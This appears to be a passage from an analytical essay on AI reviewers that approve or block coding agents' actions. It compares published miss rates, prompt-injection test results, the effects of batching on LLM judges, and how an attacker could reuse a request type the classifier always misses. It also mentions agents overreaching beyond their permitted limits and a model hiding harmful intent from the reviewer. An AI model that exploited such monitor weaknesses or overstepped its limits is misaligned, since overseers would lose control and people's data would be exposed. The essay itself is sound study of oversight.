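OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and has to ask before it does anything outside it. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user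 in the other three.

The sandbox therefore removed 93% of the decisions before they reached a model. Sandboxes are also easier to reason about than reviewers, because a program without network access can't upload contracts, whatever name it gives the operation.

In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of attempts to use prompt injection to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. The second figure drops to 90.2% if it includes deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of those extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

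OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page says the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, so it can find out who owns a file. However, the text it reads may come from a hostile agent or web page.

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs that included both products. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against Codex with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The test shows a clear benefit from OpenAI's reviewer but gives little evidence about Anthropic's, because the agent resisted nearly every attack without it. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

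Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model might make a harmful request look harmless, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

### Independent tests with unclear limits

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In each task, the request makes the user's goal clear but doesn't specify how far the agent may go.

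Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the fixed rules allow without a check. But even among the actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't think the two results contradict each other.

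In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third agent, Qwen Code. The agents' reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit.

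The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. They resubmitted the same actions with and without it:

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Harmless blocked, original request | Harmless blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
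| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers became better at telling the actions apart, not just stricter. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. The agents also behaved better when they knew the limits. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action.

The tests also measured the effect of hiding tool results from reviewers. In a common procedure that the researchers ran with nine models, reviewers that knew the limits still missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. When they could also read the earlier tool results, they missed 4%. A company could get some of this benefit safely by having its own software look up the job's owner and pass only that fact to the reviewer.

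The added sentences were complete because they came from the answer key, but real users will forget things. Also, nobody in this study was trying to deceive the reviewer.

The published miss rates differ mainly because the harmful actions did:

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real overreach by its own agents | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | Synthetic leaks | 5.7% |
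| Anthropic, August | Plainly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, before and after changes | Attacks designed to find weaknesses | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions beyond unstated limits | 70.3% of those judged |
| Yang and colleagues, three products | Actions beyond unstated limits | 54–93% |
| Yang and colleagues, three products | The same kind, with the limits stated | 8–26% |

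None of these rates is the miss rate for the accountant's company. If the company tells the software which storage accounts it owns, the upload is an obvious leak, like the synthetic ones. The higher rates are a better guide if the agent instead archives the wrong client's files because nobody specified the client.

### Whether a model reads less carefully in bulk

To save money, a company might give a model all 100 operations in one call and ask for 100 verdicts. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) make the case for batching in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at batch sizes up to 100, and the cost fell by more than 80%. Two models lost 27–36 points at the largest sizes.

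Accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If a model gets 20 of 100 items wrong in one arrangement and a different 20 wrong in another, its accuracy is 80% both times, even though 40 verdicts changed.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small models judge 2,000 social media comments for harm and grade 2,000 student answers, in random batches of 25. Assigning the items to new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions, while trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, altered at most 8.4%. Larger models changed fewer decisions when the batches changed (6–15%), and on an easy task, judging whether a review was positive, fewer than 4% of decisions changed.

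Batching also made some models more lenient. One flagged 49% of the comments when it read them one at a time and 31% in batches. Another went from 59% to 43%, and a third didn't change. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that having models check several criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of its two models also became more likely to answer "true", by an amount that depended on the criterion's position in the list.

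Position matters partly because the model writes its verdicts in order, and each verdict can depend on the earlier ones. When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in place and shuffled most of its neighbours, the decision changed 4.0% of the time for the first item and about 10–12% for items further down. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. Whoever chooses the routine requests therefore has some influence over the verdict on the harmful one, even when the reviewer is a model.

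Accuracy tends to drop at smaller batch sizes when the task is harder. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) found that accuracy held up for batches of fewer than about 16 news items or eight maths problems, then fell sharply as batches grew toward 64. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), models checked an agent's work against a list of criteria. Giving them up to five criteria per call instead of one cut their scores by as much as 35 points on coding tasks, but by no more than 6.5 on research reports. Reviewing an agent's operations is probably more like the coding tasks.

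A model can review requests less carefully in bulk, though for different reasons from a tired human reviewer. None of these experiments made harmful items as rare as one in 100, so how often a model would miss a harmful upload in a long list is unknown. The safe choice is to review each request in a separate call. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items and say that reusing the stored instructions recovers most of the extra cost. Reviewing the same batch in several shuffled orders and taking a majority vote works less well. Using nine orders cost nine times as much, and more than half of the changed decisions remained.

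### Errors that repeat

A model that checks one request at a time doesn't tire over a long batch, but it may make the same mistake every time. Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 forbidden actions in Yang and colleagues' original runs and 77 when they resubmitted the same requests, so it missed at least 71 of them both times. Claude Code's reviewer was less consistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

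Suppose an attacker finds one kind of dangerous request that the classifier always approves, and uses it ten times. The classifier catches none of them, even if it catches 89% of dangerous requests overall. A person with an independent 13.6% chance of catching each request has a 77% chance of catching at least one of the ten (1 − 0.864¹⁰). This calculation overestimates people, who also miss some disguises every time, but it shows that a reviewer with a lower average catch rate can still be useful against a repeated attack.

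Many companies also use the same classifier with the same default rules, so an attacker who finds a weakness at one company may be able to exploit it at others. But a correction can reach all of them at once, as it did after Apollo's tests. A company that keeps its logs can run an improved classifier over everything the old one approved. This may reveal that a file was leaked, though it can't get the file back.

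### What is left for the person

If the classifier sends the accountant only what it flags, harmful requests should make up a much larger share of what she reads. How much larger depends on its false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 operations are harmful:

| Classifier's error rates | Flagged | Harmful share of flagged items | Harmful items she never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% missed, 0.4% false alarms (Anthropic, two separate tests) | About 130 | 69% | 11 |
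| 67% missed, 42% false alarms (Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, limits unstated) | About 4,200 | 0.8% | 67 |
| 8% missed, 2% false alarms (the same, limits stated) | About 290 | 32% | 8 |

In the first row, more than half of the requests she reads are harmful, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect. In the second row, the classifier passes her thousands of requests without any useful guidance.

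People can still approve harmful requests that have been correctly flagged. In Yan's experiment, automated review raised the share of overreaching actions among the prompts from 7 in 18 to 7 in 10, but people still approved 46% of those actions. If the accountant approved 46% of the 89 harmful requests flagged in the first row, 41 of them would run, on top of the 11 that the classifier missed. If the company blocked every flagged request, only those 11 would run, but about 40 harmless requests would be blocked too. It therefore makes sense to let the accountant overrule the classifier on minor matters, but not on the worst kinds of harm.

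The human reviewer also can't correct the classifier when it wrongly approves an operation. If she checked 100 of the approved operations at random, she would have only about an 11% chance of finding any of the 11 harmful ones. It would be better for her to review certain kinds of request regardless of how the classifier rates them.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's customers, describes some engineers who already divide the work this way. One at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each code review himself before it goes to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes payroll software, checks every action by hand when he works on production systems. These are a vendor's success stories, so they show what some customers do but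 not how well it works. Anthropic also says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

If the accountant's company forbade the upload, it could have a model check the other 59 file operations one at a time. She would no longer have to review them, but she would still have 40 payments to read.
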